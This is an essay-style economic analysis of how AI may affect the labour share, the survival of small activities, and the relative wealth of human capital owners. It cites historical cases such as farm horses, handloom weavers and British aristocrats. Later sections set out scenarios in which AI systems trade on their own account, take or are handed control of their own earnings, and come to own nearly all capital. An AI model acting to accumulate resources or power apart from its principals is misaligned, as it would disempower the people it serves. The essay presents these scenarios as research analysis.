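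Stansbury and Summers (2020) argue in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* that workers became less able to claim part of their employers' profits. They estimate that the extra pay workers got this way fell from 12% of the net output of US companies outside finance in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s, as unions shrank and shareholders became more demanding.

These estimates overlap, so they add up to more than the whole decline. A firm that moves production abroad also weakens its union, and a firm that automates well may come to dominate its market. Profits provide a partial test of these explanations. If firms had only added more machines of the same kind, the return on each would normally have fallen. Phillips quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital is high by historical standards and moved to a higher level after the pandemic. That suggests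 market power, weak bargaining or better machines. Which of these is the cause affects whether a decline can be reversed. Governments can break up a monopoly or strengthen unions, but firms would still have machines that do the job more cheaply.

### AI's part so far

The US labour share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so about seven of the eleven percentage points it has lost since 2000 were gone well before chatbots came into wide use. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg attributes the gains to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. On this account, AI has so far mainly concentrated income in fewer firms. Daco also thinks the labour share could fall below 50%.

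Others give AI a larger role. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the latest fall at least partly to AI adoption, and Phillips mentions researchers who think AI is already holding down pay. Neither article estimates AI's effect on the labour share. Productivity, profits and AI spending have all risen together, but this would also happen if AI's arrival had only coincided with a boom in profits. The dot-com boom is a more hopeful precedent. A few firms took the early gains, then cheap software spread and wages rose, though Roytburg warns that AI may not follow the same timetable.

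Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions*, compare European regions from 2000 onwards and find that each doubling of a region's AI innovation, as measured by patents, goes with a fall of 0.5% to 1.6% in its labour share. The loss falls mainly on workers with high or medium skills, through lower wages. If the relationship held for ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, the labour share would fall by between 5% and 15% of its value, whereas in models of full automation it falls to zero. But there is little reason to expect the relationship to hold that long, because the patents mostly cover older and narrower kinds of AI, and a system may replace workers outside the region that invented it.

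### Has capital replaced labour?

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily firms swap labour for capital. If it is 0.6, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use 0.6% more capital per worker. Below one, capital and labour are gross complements, and above one they are gross substitutes. With technology fixed and an elasticity σ,

capital's income / labour's income is proportional to (capital / labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

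Suppose labour starts with 53% of income and capital per worker doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.6, labour's share rises to 64%. If σ is 1.25, as Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate, labour's share falls to just under 50%.

Most studies find that capital and labour are complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and puts the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2022) collects 3,186 estimates, which average 0.9. After correcting for weak methods and for journals' preference for some results, it concludes that the true elasticity is nearer 0.3.

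If these reviews are right, capital accumulation should have raised labour's share, so something else must have lowered it. Trade, market power, weaker unions and a kind of automation that the elasticity does not measure could each have done so. The studies measure how firms choose among existing machines when wages and interest rates change. A new machine that can do a task previously only people could do adds to those choices. The elasticity for that task may rise from nearly zero to infinity, while the average for the economy barely moves until such tasks make up a large part of all work.

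That makes past estimates a poor guide to full automation. They come from a period when every machine needed people to drive it, repair it or decide what it should make. In Growiec and colleagues' model, physical capital and cognitive work remain complements even when AI can do all the cognitive work, yet labour's share still goes to zero. An estimate of 0.6 for capital as a whole is therefore compatible with a future in which workers receive almost none of the income.

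### The share as a warning sign

The labour share and output growth together show whether workers' total pay is shrinking. If the labour share keeps falling at its latest yearly rate of 1.6%, real output has to grow by slightly more than 1.6% a year for total pay to keep rising. This calculation ignores any difference between consumer prices and the prices of business output.

The labour share does not measure how close workers are to the survival floor. It contains no information about rent or food prices, about which workers lose, or about whether they own any of the capital that gains. For example, a poor farming village can have a labour share near 100% during a famine.

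A high labour share does not prove that workers are safe, either. In Korinek and Suh's example, labour still receives 78% of income just before wages collapse, so an economist watching only the labour share would see little cause for alarm.

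## Activities that shrank and activities that vanished

The labour share covers all paid work, so it can hold steady while particular activities disappear. Some disappear even though people still want what they produce. In 2009 Kodak stopped making Kodachrome, a colour slide film with devoted users. It needed special chemicals to develop, and the last laboratory that developed it, in Kansas, stopped at the end of 2010. Photographers who still had rolls could no longer turn them into colour slides.

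### The minimum-scale condition

Kodachrome's remaining users were too few to cover its *fixed costs*, which stay roughly the same however much a business sells. A film factory needs its machinery, and people who can run it, whether it makes a thousand rolls or a million. Let *Y* be total spending in the economy, *s* the activity's share of it and *F* its yearly fixed costs. Let *m* be its margin, the fraction of sales left after paying the costs that do vary with sales. The activity survives if

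m·s·Y ≥ F

Suppose total spending is 1,000 and an activity has a 10% share of it, a 20% margin before fixed costs, and fixed costs of 10. Its sales of 100 leave 20, twice what it needs to cover its fixed costs. If total spending later triples to 3,000 but the activity's share falls to 2%, its sales of 60 leave 12, and it barely survives. If its fixed costs then rise to 15, it closes, even though customers still spend 60% as much on it as they did at first.

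The smallest share on which the activity can survive is F/(m·Y). In the example, it starts at 5%. Growth alone would cut it to 1.7%, but higher fixed costs keep it at 2.5%. If fixed costs grow as fast as the economy, the minimum stays at 5%, and a share that keeps shrinking will reach it no matter how rich everyone becomes.

An activity that covers its own costs can still vanish if its suppliers close, which they may do when their other customers leave, because they have fixed costs too. It also needs enough trainees to replace the people who retire and to make a school or workshop worth running. In 2017 the Heritage Crafts Association, a British charity, listed four crafts as extinct in the UK, including making cricket balls by hand. English cricketers were still playing, but with balls bought from abroad.

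A slump of only a few years can close an activity permanently, because reopening usually costs more than staying open. Suppose that reopening the activity in the example would cost 60, for new equipment and for teaching a skill nobody has practised in years, and that investors want a return of 10%. The activity would then have to earn 21 a year to reopen, which is 6 more than it needed to stay open.

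### Baumol's cost disease

Fixed costs tend to rise as an economy gets richer. William Baumol and William Bowen explained why in *Performing Arts* (1966), a study of why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. A string quartet needs the same four players for the same half hour as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produces far more per hour. Factory pay rises with output, and musicians' pay has to follow or they will find other work. The labour cost of anything is

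cost per unit = hourly wage / output per hour

If output per hour and wages both grow by 2% a year in the rest of the economy but output per hour in music doesn't grow, the price of a concert relative to factory goods doubles in about 35 years. So when an activity's fixed costs are mostly pay, its minimum share hardly falls.

The cost disease alone doesn't end an activity, because the growth that makes concerts more expensive also makes audiences richer. If audiences keep spending the same share of their income on concerts, ticket revenue keeps up with musicians' pay. Concerts are in danger when their costs rise while that share falls.

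AI could raise or lower fixed costs. It can do an orchestra's accounts, marketing and grant applications cheaply. If it also drove down wages, as in the wage collapse Korinek and Suh describe, musicians would become cheap to hire and the cost disease would reverse. But the rent on the concert hall might still rise, and many former ticket buyers would have less to spend.

### Five cases

In each of these cases, a more efficient rival took most of the market or, in chess, became unbeatable. The last column shows which term of the condition contributed most to the outcome.

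| Activity | Share | Level | Deciding term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US farming | 7.7% of GDP in 1930, 0.7% in 2002 | Output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2021 | *Y* grew faster than *s* fell |
| Horses and mules on US farms | 89% of farm horsepower in 1920, 3% in 1960 | 21 million horsepower, later 3 million | *m* became negative |
| British cotton handloom weavers | About 94% of looms in 1820, 15% in 1850 | 240,000 weavers, later about 43,000 | *m* shrank to almost nothing |
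| Swiss mechanical watches | Roughly 40% of the world's watches in 1970, 1% or less now | Far fewer watches, but higher revenue | *m* rose |
| Human chess | No human can now beat the best programs | Over 200 million accounts on the largest site in 2025 | *s* held up, because people want human games |

The farming figures come from the US Department of Agriculture. Between 1930 and 2002, the economy grew about thirteenfold after inflation and farming's share of it fell to one-eleventh of its 1930 level, so farming's income rose slightly. People spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, but they can't replace food with something else.

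The number of farm workers in the United States fell from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later, while the population more than tripled, according to the economic historians Steckel and White. Many small farms also disappeared. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that without the tractor the country would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960. A tractor is a fixed cost that pays off over many acres, and in an early survey of the Dakotas, 44% of farmers who bought one also took on more land.

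Horses at first lost share of farm power without providing less of it. By Olmstead and Rhode's figures, tractors provided 11% of farm horsepower by 1920, but the animals' total had risen since 1910 because farms were using more power. Over the next forty years, total horsepower nearly quadrupled while the animals' share fell 26-fold, so the power they provided fell by a factor of seven. The number of horses and mules fell just as steeply, from 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960, according to Kilby (2007), *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*. Farmers kept many of their old animals and bred fewer new ones, and most of the animals did not go to slaughter.

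For decades, studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors, partly because farmers switching to tractors lowered the prices of horses and feed. The similar costs could therefore be mistaken for stable coexistence. Early tractors could plough but couldn't weed between growing crops, so farmers still used horses for that work until manufacturers solved the problem in the 1920s. Horses also needed care as well as feed. In 1944 American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules, or about 70 hours per animal, and those hours grew more expensive as wages rose, an example of the cost disease that also affected orchestras.

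Handloom weavers' pay collapsed before their jobs did. George Wood, in his 1910 history of cotton wages, estimated that a weaver earned about 20 shillings a week in 1806, 8 in 1820 and 6 in 1830. Real pay dropped by less, because food prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, too few to explain most of the early fall. Spinning machines had made yarn cheap and created a boom in weaving, the work was easy to learn, and newcomers kept arriving. The power loom then removed any chance of pay recovering.

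Hand-weavers had tiny fixed costs because a loom fitted into a cottage, so the trade lasted for decades on pay that barely fed them. Low fixed costs protect an activity, but they can trap the people who depend on it for a living. Hand-weaving still survives in the Outer Hebrides, where an Act of Parliament reserves the name Harris Tweed for cloth that islanders weave at home.

The Swiss watch industry survived competition from quartz watches by charging more for mechanical ones. Quartz watches, which arrived in 1969, kept better time and soon cost far less. Jobs in the Swiss industry fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to little more than 30,000 in the mid-1980s. The surviving firms then sold mechanical watches as luxuries. These now make up about a third of the watches Switzerland exports but more than four fifths of their value, and employment has recovered to around 65,000. The recovery was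 less certain than these figures suggest. When the American owners of the watchmaker Zenith ordered it to scrap its tools for mechanical movements in 1975, a foreman named Charles Vermot hid them in an attic, and Zenith used them to restart production in the 1980s.

Chess has thrived since the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Spectators want to watch people play, most players want a human opponent, and a board costs very little. Anyone can now also use a computer as a cheap coach. But prize money at the very top has not kept up. The 2024 world championship had a prize fund of $2.5 million, about the same as Kasparov's 1993 match against Nigel Short but worth less than half as much after inflation.

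### Music, pictures and words

Recorded music shows why it matters which share the condition uses. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days (*AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). In April it received 75,000 a day, or 44% (*AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically bots playing songs to collect royalties. If the fraud rate is still that high, real people's plays of AI music make up less than half a per cent of all streams. Musicians are paid for what listeners play, so losing half of the uploads has cost them little so far.

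This is partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. A service that promoted them, perhaps because they cost less in royalties, might get very different figures. Deezer also sells its detection software, which gives it a reason to stress the problem.

Fraud matters because of how streaming services divide royalties. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and others pay *pro rata*, meaning that an artist's share of the royalties equals their share of all streams. If AI tracks took 3% of a fixed pool, every musician's royalties would fall by 3%. A star would hardly notice, but someone just covering the cost of a studio might stop recording. Deezer withholds royalties from streams it identifies as fraudulent. It also quotes a much gloomier forecast from CISAC, the international body for authors' and composers'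 collecting societies, that nearly 25% of creators' revenues are at risk by 2028.

Human sellers of stock images have already lost market share to AI. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) study a large platform for these ready-made pictures, which businesses and journalists license. In December 2022 the platform began to accept AI images on most subjects but not those involving brand names, which served as a comparison group. Total sales rose by 39%, and buyers got more variety and somewhat better quality. But sales of images made without AI fell substantially, and about 23% of the sellers who made them left the platform.

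Niche subjects went almost entirely to AI. The minimum-scale condition may explain this, because a photographer has to pay for a whole shoot from a handful of sales, while another AI image costs almost nothing. The platform also charges the same for every image, so photographers couldn't raise their prices as the Swiss watchmakers did. Photographers lost less of the market for pictures of people, perhaps because sellers need a legal release from the person shown, which is harder to get for an AI image.

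On Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, 22% of new illustrations were AI-generated within weeks of the launch of a popular image generator in October 2022, but only 4% of comics. Comics need characters who look the same from one panel to the next, which image generators did badly at the time. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses comic artists as a comparison group and finds that illustrators who didn't use AI cut their uploads by 10.1%. Those who linked to a commercial site, such as one selling subscriptions, cut theirs by 14.3%. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, and artists need that attention to find paying customers. Later image generators keep characters consistent much better, so comics have probably lost some of their protection.

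A platform's rules can change how much people create. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Fu, 2026) found that artists became less active on a Chinese art site that launched an AI image generator and more active, at least for a while, on another that banned AI art.

Early losses in writing and translation were modest. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) find that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT, such as writing, soon got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) estimates that the United States had about 28,000 fewer translator jobs by 2023 because of machine translation. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) finds more evidence of artists as a whole moving to different tasks than of immediate harm. All these studies look at much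 weaker AI than exists now. They also can't show whether enough beginners are still entering these trades, and a shortage might take decades to become obvious.

### Will buyers pay for a human maker?

Human work could keep its share of spending, even where machines do better, if buyers care who made it. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human than for an AI equivalent.

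They may not behave that way with their own money. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people design small computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and had an AI design others on its own. Buyers named the most they would pay to play each game instead of a plain version of it. They then paid a randomly drawn price if it was below their limit, so they had no reason to lie. In the first study, their limits averaged 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Professional designers and artists made better games than amateurs, but the AI's games were still better than theirs.

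Telling buyers who had designed each game made no measurable difference to the AI's advantage. Across the studies, the AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more to buyers who didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more to those who did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human designers either. The AI did better even though it had only one attempt at each design and couldn't test it, while people could revise theirs three times.

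These results may not apply to every market. An AI wrote the code for every game, so none was handmade in the way a violin is, and buyers played for about a minute without knowing anything about the designer. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to the creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets with stars, such as music and books. Buyers in those markets may have followed an artist for years.

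Experiments with art and music suggest the opposite. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews research that found people like a painting less and think it less valuable when they hear that an AI made it. These experiments mostly measure opinions rather than payments, which may explain part of the conflict with the games experiment.

Buyers also need to know what they are getting if they are to act on a preference for human work. Chen and colleagues analyse an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. The median score was 60%, barely better than guessing. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, at least a third chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a human had made it. Music listeners make similar mistakes. In a survey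 for Deezer (2026), 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but nearly 57% of the people who joined Deezer from other services that October brought at least one such track with them.

Chess organisers can search players for phones and Harris Tweed inspectors can visit the loom, but a novelist has no obvious way to prove that a book was written without AI. Where proof is possible, it costs money, which adds to the fixed costs of human production.

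### Where the comparison with horses fails

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that people's role in production would shrink as the horse's had. The comparison at least shows that a long record of surviving new machines is weak evidence of surviving the next one. Britain's horses became more numerous during the railway age because they hauled goods to and from the stations, but comparative advantage did not save them once their upkeep cost more than their work was worth.

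Horses owned nothing, so when tractors made farms more productive, the gains went to farmers, landowners and people who bought food. Unlike horses, people with shares, land or a pension can support themselves without working.

The tractor freed tens of millions of acres that had grown animal feed. Olmstead and Rhode think this almost certainly lowered crop prices and added to the pressure for government farm programmes. Unlike horses, American farmers hurt by the tractor could vote and demand public money.

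Horse numbers recovered only because people with money enjoyed keeping them. Almost all of America's horses are now kept for recreation, and the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* puts the total at 6.65 million in 2023. An earlier survey for the same organisation, which Kilby quotes, found 9.2 million in 2003. The surveys may not be fully comparable, but a population kept for recreation can shrink again when tastes or land prices change. People with no property and no effective vote would be similarly dependent on other people's preferences.

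## Whether human owners can keep pace

People who live off shares, land or pension savings don't depend on wages. But they could still fall behind other owners who save more, invest better or have access to opportunities they lack, even if no human or machine ever seized any property.

### The index-fund argument

An *index fund* holds a slice of every company on a list, such as the large American companies in the S&P 500. A broader fund could, in principle, hold a slice of all the capital in the world. Someone who owned a millionth of that capital through the fund, and reinvested the same share of their income as everyone else, would always own a millionth. If the world's capital grew a thousandfold, so would their wealth, and they wouldn't need any talent for business.

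Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes how the same thing could happen without such a fund. Once AI gives investment advice, everyone can get about equally good advice and so earn about the same return. Everyone's wealth then grows enormously, but their shares of the total stay roughly the same. The essay gives several reasons this might not happen, but for investors who expect it, the essay favors index funds over bets on particular AI companies, because picking the wrong companies could mean missing an enormous gain.

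One doubt it raises is that fortunes are divided among heirs. If an owner has four children and each of them has four, each grandchild inherits only a sixteenth of the original fortune. But capital growing by 10% a year multiplies sixteenfold in 29 years, so at that rate the grandchildren would still be richer than their grandparents.

### Why existing owners lose share

Beren Millidge (2024), an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people would lose most of their share even if they started with all the capital and the transition was peaceful.

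One reason human owners may fall behind is that the most valuable capital may be new. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland, with modest and predictable returns. Factories and railways earned more and could multiply, so industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners. Today's owners may be similarly slow to invest in whatever AI makes valuable. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that homeowners are badly placed because a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Little of its value is in the land, since the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Yet the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate.

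Index funds would solve this problem only if they included the new firms. Existing funds mostly track established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from companies that are small or don't exist yet. Some of these companies need so little outside money that their founders never have to sell much of their stake. This was true of many websites and apps, but it is less obviously true of companies that need power stations and data centres.

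Millidge also expects human owners to lose value to AI systems that trade on their own account. Suppose such a system borrows money from people at 8% and earns 20% with it. It keeps the difference, and can later invest without borrowing. To prevent this, the lenders would have to act as a monopoly and charge every borrower the most it could pay, which they could do only if they knew what each project would earn. Feudal landlords came close, because harvests were fairly predictable and tenants had nowhere else to go, but they didn't know what factories would earn.

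Fast growth shrinks the existing owners' share of the total, because most of the capital that exists after a boom is new. Owning a company also gives people little control over it. Someone with shares in a thousand firms can't monitor every firm's managers, and AI managers would be faster and better informed than any human shareholder. People might therefore lose practical control of the economy long before they lost legal ownership of it.

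Most of these mechanisms also move wealth from one group of people to another, as when a founder's company outgrows an old family firm. Humanity as a whole loses share only if AI systems keep some of the gains for themselves. A company whose work is all done by AI still belongs to its shareholders. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy. Trammell and Patel assume that people will own and inherit AI entrepreneurs. If so, newcomers would stop diluting old fortunes, and the heirs of today's rich would end up with nearly everything.

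### Leakage and growth

*Leakage* is the part of new wealth that goes to newcomers, including AI systems, and not to existing owners. Millidge gives the example of a 1% leak in each "round", roughly an economic generation. In the simplest formula, the leak ℓ is a fraction of everything the owners have at the end of a round. If total wealth grows by *g* per round, then

owners' wealth after a round = wealth before × (1 + *g*)(1 − ℓ)

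owners' share after *n* rounds = starting share × (1 − ℓ)^*n*

With a 1% leak, wealth must grow by about 1.01% per round for the owners to break even. Below that rate, the leak is larger than the new wealth, so the owners end each round with less than they started with.

If newcomers take only part of the *new* wealth, the multiplier is 1 + *g*(1 − ℓ), which is at least one while the economy grows. Millidge thinks incumbents probably capture less than half of the value created in a changing economy. The table compares the two kinds of leak for owners who start with all the wealth.

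| Growth per round | Leak per round | Share after 100 rounds | Wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% of all wealth | 37% | 5,000 times the start |
| 0.5% | 1% of all wealth | 37% | 0.6 times |
| 10% | Half of new wealth | 1% | 130 times |
| 0.5% | Half of new wealth | 78% | 1.3 times |

The owners in the third row lose nearly all of their share and still become 130 times richer. Newcomers make the old owners poorer only if they reduce the value of what those owners already have, for example by taking an old company's customers.

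Owners also have living expenses. Suppose capital earns 3% a year, 1% leaks away and the owner spends 4% of what remains. The owner's wealth then shrinks by about 2% a year (1.03 × 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.979). If capital earned 10%, the owner's wealth would grow by about 4.5% a year with the same leak and spending rate.

### What happened to the aristocrats

Millidge's main historical example is the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years of the start of the Industrial Revolution. This was a loss of relative power, but Millidge thinks that many aristocrats' descendants live at least as well as they would have without industrialization.

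British probate grants, which give the value of what people leave when they die, allow a partial test. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) covers grants for 3,074 hereditary peers, about three quarters of those who died in that period. According to *The British aristocracy*, an article in The Conversation on the same research, peers left an average of more than £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

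Bond and Morton date the start of the decline in peers' fortunes to just after the First World War, when Britain had been industrial for over a century. Competition from industrialists is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Taxes are a more likely cause. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled from 20% to 40% in 1920 and later reached 80%. Some of the apparent loss is probably wealth that peers hid from the tax. The peers' fortunes broadly followed those of the richest 1%, whose share of Britain's wealth fell from about 70% around 1900 to less than 20% in the early 1980s.

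*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) finds that peers' wealth has since returned to Victorian levels in real terms, but not relative to the rest of the economy. The aristocracy lost its share for good, even though its real wealth largely recovered after falling by about three quarters. Even at the lowest point, the average peer had far more than he needed to survive.

The records start in 1858, too late to show how much share the landowners lost to the first industrialists. They also leave out wealth in family trusts, which held many of the great estates. Bond and Morton find no link between peers' wealth and farmland prices, and infer that peers had moved much of their money out of land early on. That inference is weak if the records left out much of their land. Rich businessmen also received new peerages, and their fortunes hid the decline of older families between the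 wars.

Still, the British case partly supports the index-fund argument. Owners who could buy into the new economy kept up with other rich people, and their largest losses came during a period of war and high taxes. Landowners in countries that had revolutions or land reforms often did far worse.

### Unequal saving and unequal returns

People who start without capital get nothing from its growth. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no stocks in 2022, even through a fund. Of the publicly traded stock that American households own, the richest 1% hold 54% and the poorer half hold 1%.

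The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for stocks. If nearly all income came from capital, income would become about as unequal as ownership. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

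Owners' shares of total wealth would stay stable only if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same rate of tax and suffered no shocks to their wealth. But the rich tend to save a larger share of their income. Suppose capital returns 10% a year, and one owner reinvests 90% of the income while another reinvests half. After fifty years, the first has 74 times their starting wealth and the second has 11 times. The second owner has fallen far behind the first but can spend 11 times as much as at the start.

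The rich also tend to earn higher returns, partly because they can pay for better advice and partly because some investments are closed to small savers. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. They attribute this mostly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value and that a firm can't describe publicly without helping its rivals. Small savers can't examine such firms privately, as large investors can.

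Small savers get some indirect access. Anyone with Microsoft shares, for example, owns a little of OpenAI. AI might also make it easier to value private firms or cheaper to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel think these changes could narrow the gap in returns but probably won't close it.

They also point out that a family that spends its capital after full automation would have almost no way to rebuild it. Today, someone who loses their savings can usually go back to work. Without wages, a family with a small share could lose all of it through a run of bad investments or one extravagant heir, and only charity or public money could restore it.

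### Which investors' shares vanish

Economists call the study of who ends up with the wealth in a market *market selection*. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley analyse an economy where people can trade claims on every possible event and where total resources stay within fixed limits. In the long run, investors survive only if no one else has a higher value of

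ln β − D

Here β measures patience, the weight an investor gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. D measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth, and is zero when the investor's probabilities are exactly right. Every investor with a lower value than the leader eventually consumes almost nothing.

The losses can be slow. Suppose two investors have equally accurate beliefs, value every percentage gain in consumption equally, and have discount factors (β) of 0.96 and 0.97. The less patient investor's consumption falls by about 1% a year relative to the other's, the same rate as Millidge's leak. Mistaken beliefs can cause larger losses. An investor who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, and bets accordingly against someone who knows better, loses about 2% per toss relative to the opponent.

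In Blume and Easley's economy, a vanishing share means vanishing consumption because the total is limited. In a growing economy it need not. Once the more patient investor owns nearly everything, the other's consumption changes each year by a factor of

(1 + *g*) × 0.96/0.97

It therefore keeps rising as long as the economy grows by more than about 1.04% a year.

Attitudes to risk matter even if everyone saves at the same rate. Trammell and Patel describe the *Kelly rule*, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. If some people roughly follow it, and everyone has the same opportunities, those people will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. Suppose a repeated bet is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 50%. The average gain is 5%, but someone who stakes everything each round typically loses a fifth of their wealth every two rounds, since 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. Someone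 following the Kelly rule stakes a sixth of their wealth each round and typically gains about 0.4% a round. Someone who never bets also ends up with a negligible share, but still has all the money they started with.

Human owners could lose share to AI investors by forecasting badly, misjudging risks, or saving less. An index fund would protect them against the first two, but they might still spend their returns out of impatience, and they would have to spend some on food and other needs. An AI system with few running costs might reinvest almost everything it earned.

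### When the gains are not for sale

Andrew Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models households that can buy shares in listed AI companies but not founders' stakes, shares in private firms or shares in firms that don't exist yet. In the model, a sudden advance in AI multiplies total consumption by 1 + η and the household's share of it by φ, a number below one. Its consumption is therefore multiplied by

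φ(1 + η)

In the main example, output rises by 50% and the household's share of it falls by half, so the household's consumption falls by 25% (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). In a more extreme example, output rises tenfold but the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, so its consumption halves. It would have needed to keep a tenth of its former share to break even.

Listed AI shares partly insure households against an AI advance that would leave them worse off, because the shares' dividends grow when that happens. Households therefore bid up the price. In the model, if the chance of such an advance is 1% a year and there is no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares. If households could also buy the private stakes in AI companies, they could insure themselves against the loss.

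Chen had AI agents write almost all of the paper, and warns that one of its propositions, about households blocking AI development, is incorrect as written. The examples above don't depend on that proposition. Their main weakness is that the model assumes that the household's share falls instead of explaining why. The fall also comes mostly from lost wages, so a household that already lived on capital would be less exposed.

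Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is less worried about human investors. People could have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money now. He thinks this would fail only if the AI advisers were seriously misaligned, meaning they pursued something other than their clients' interests.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, replies that good investment advice is useless if the law bars people from following it. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A stock-market listing removes that barrier, but earlier investors keep the gains made before the listing.

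The same laws would presumably exclude most AI systems too, and Duvenaud accepts this. But a few systems might get in because they were part of the new companies, and they could then copy themselves and expand quickly. Davidson thinks the barriers would mainly concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest. That seems more likely as long as AI systems can't own anything. Even if they could earn wages, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Some might still earn more than their costs, as some companies do in competitive markets.

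### A human economy beside an AI economy

Growiec and colleagues consider what happens if AI systems come to control their own earnings. Companies might hand over that control voluntarily to gain market share, or the systems might take it. The systems could hold assets as legal persons, through human front men or illegally. People and AI systems would then both build up physical capital and respect each other's property.

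Growiec and colleagues expect the share of capital that is *AI-owned* to approach 100%. They count capital as AI-owned if AI systems control its returns, whatever its legal form. The AI economy would capture all the benefits of faster growth, while the human economy stayed relatively stagnant. Inequality among people might fall. The researchers do not derive this expectation from a model of how humans and AI systems save and invest.

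If AI systems started with 1% of all capital and expanded it by 20% a year, while people's capital grew by 3%, the AI systems would own half of the total after about 30 years and 99% after about 60. At the 60-year mark, people would have nearly six times as much capital as they started with.

If people were free to invest in the AI economy, they would move their money there, and the gap in growth rates could not last. An AI economy that could finance its own growth might have no reason to sell them shares, but while capital was scarce it would probably pay high interest on loans. People who lent to it could become much richer than those who kept their money in the human economy, even as their share of total wealth shrank.

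In either case, much depends on which resources the two economies have to share. Growiec and colleagues warn of conflict over the planet's finite energy, land and minerals. People with six times as much capital would not be better off if AI buyers had bid up the price of food and electricity tenfold.

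## Land, energy and the price of staying alive

Food, housing and energy all depend on resources that AI systems can also use. A field can grow wheat or hold solar panels for a data centre, and it usually goes to whoever pays more.

### A fixed supply of land

Land is a *fixed factor*, an input to production that investment cannot increase. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds it to a standard production function:

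Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the labour of people and AI systems together, K is capital and W is land. The exponents are positive and add up to one, so doubling every input doubles output. Under competition, each input's exponent is its share of income. If c is 0.1, landowners receive 10% of all income.

The wage is labour's marginal product:

wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b·W^c

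Suppose that AI systems and capital multiply until L and K are both λ times as large, on the same amount of land. The wage then changes by a factor of

λ^(a−1) × λ^b = λ^(a+b−1) = λ^(−c)

Output grows by a factor of λ^(1−c). Landowners receive a constant share of it, so the rent on each acre grows by the same factor.

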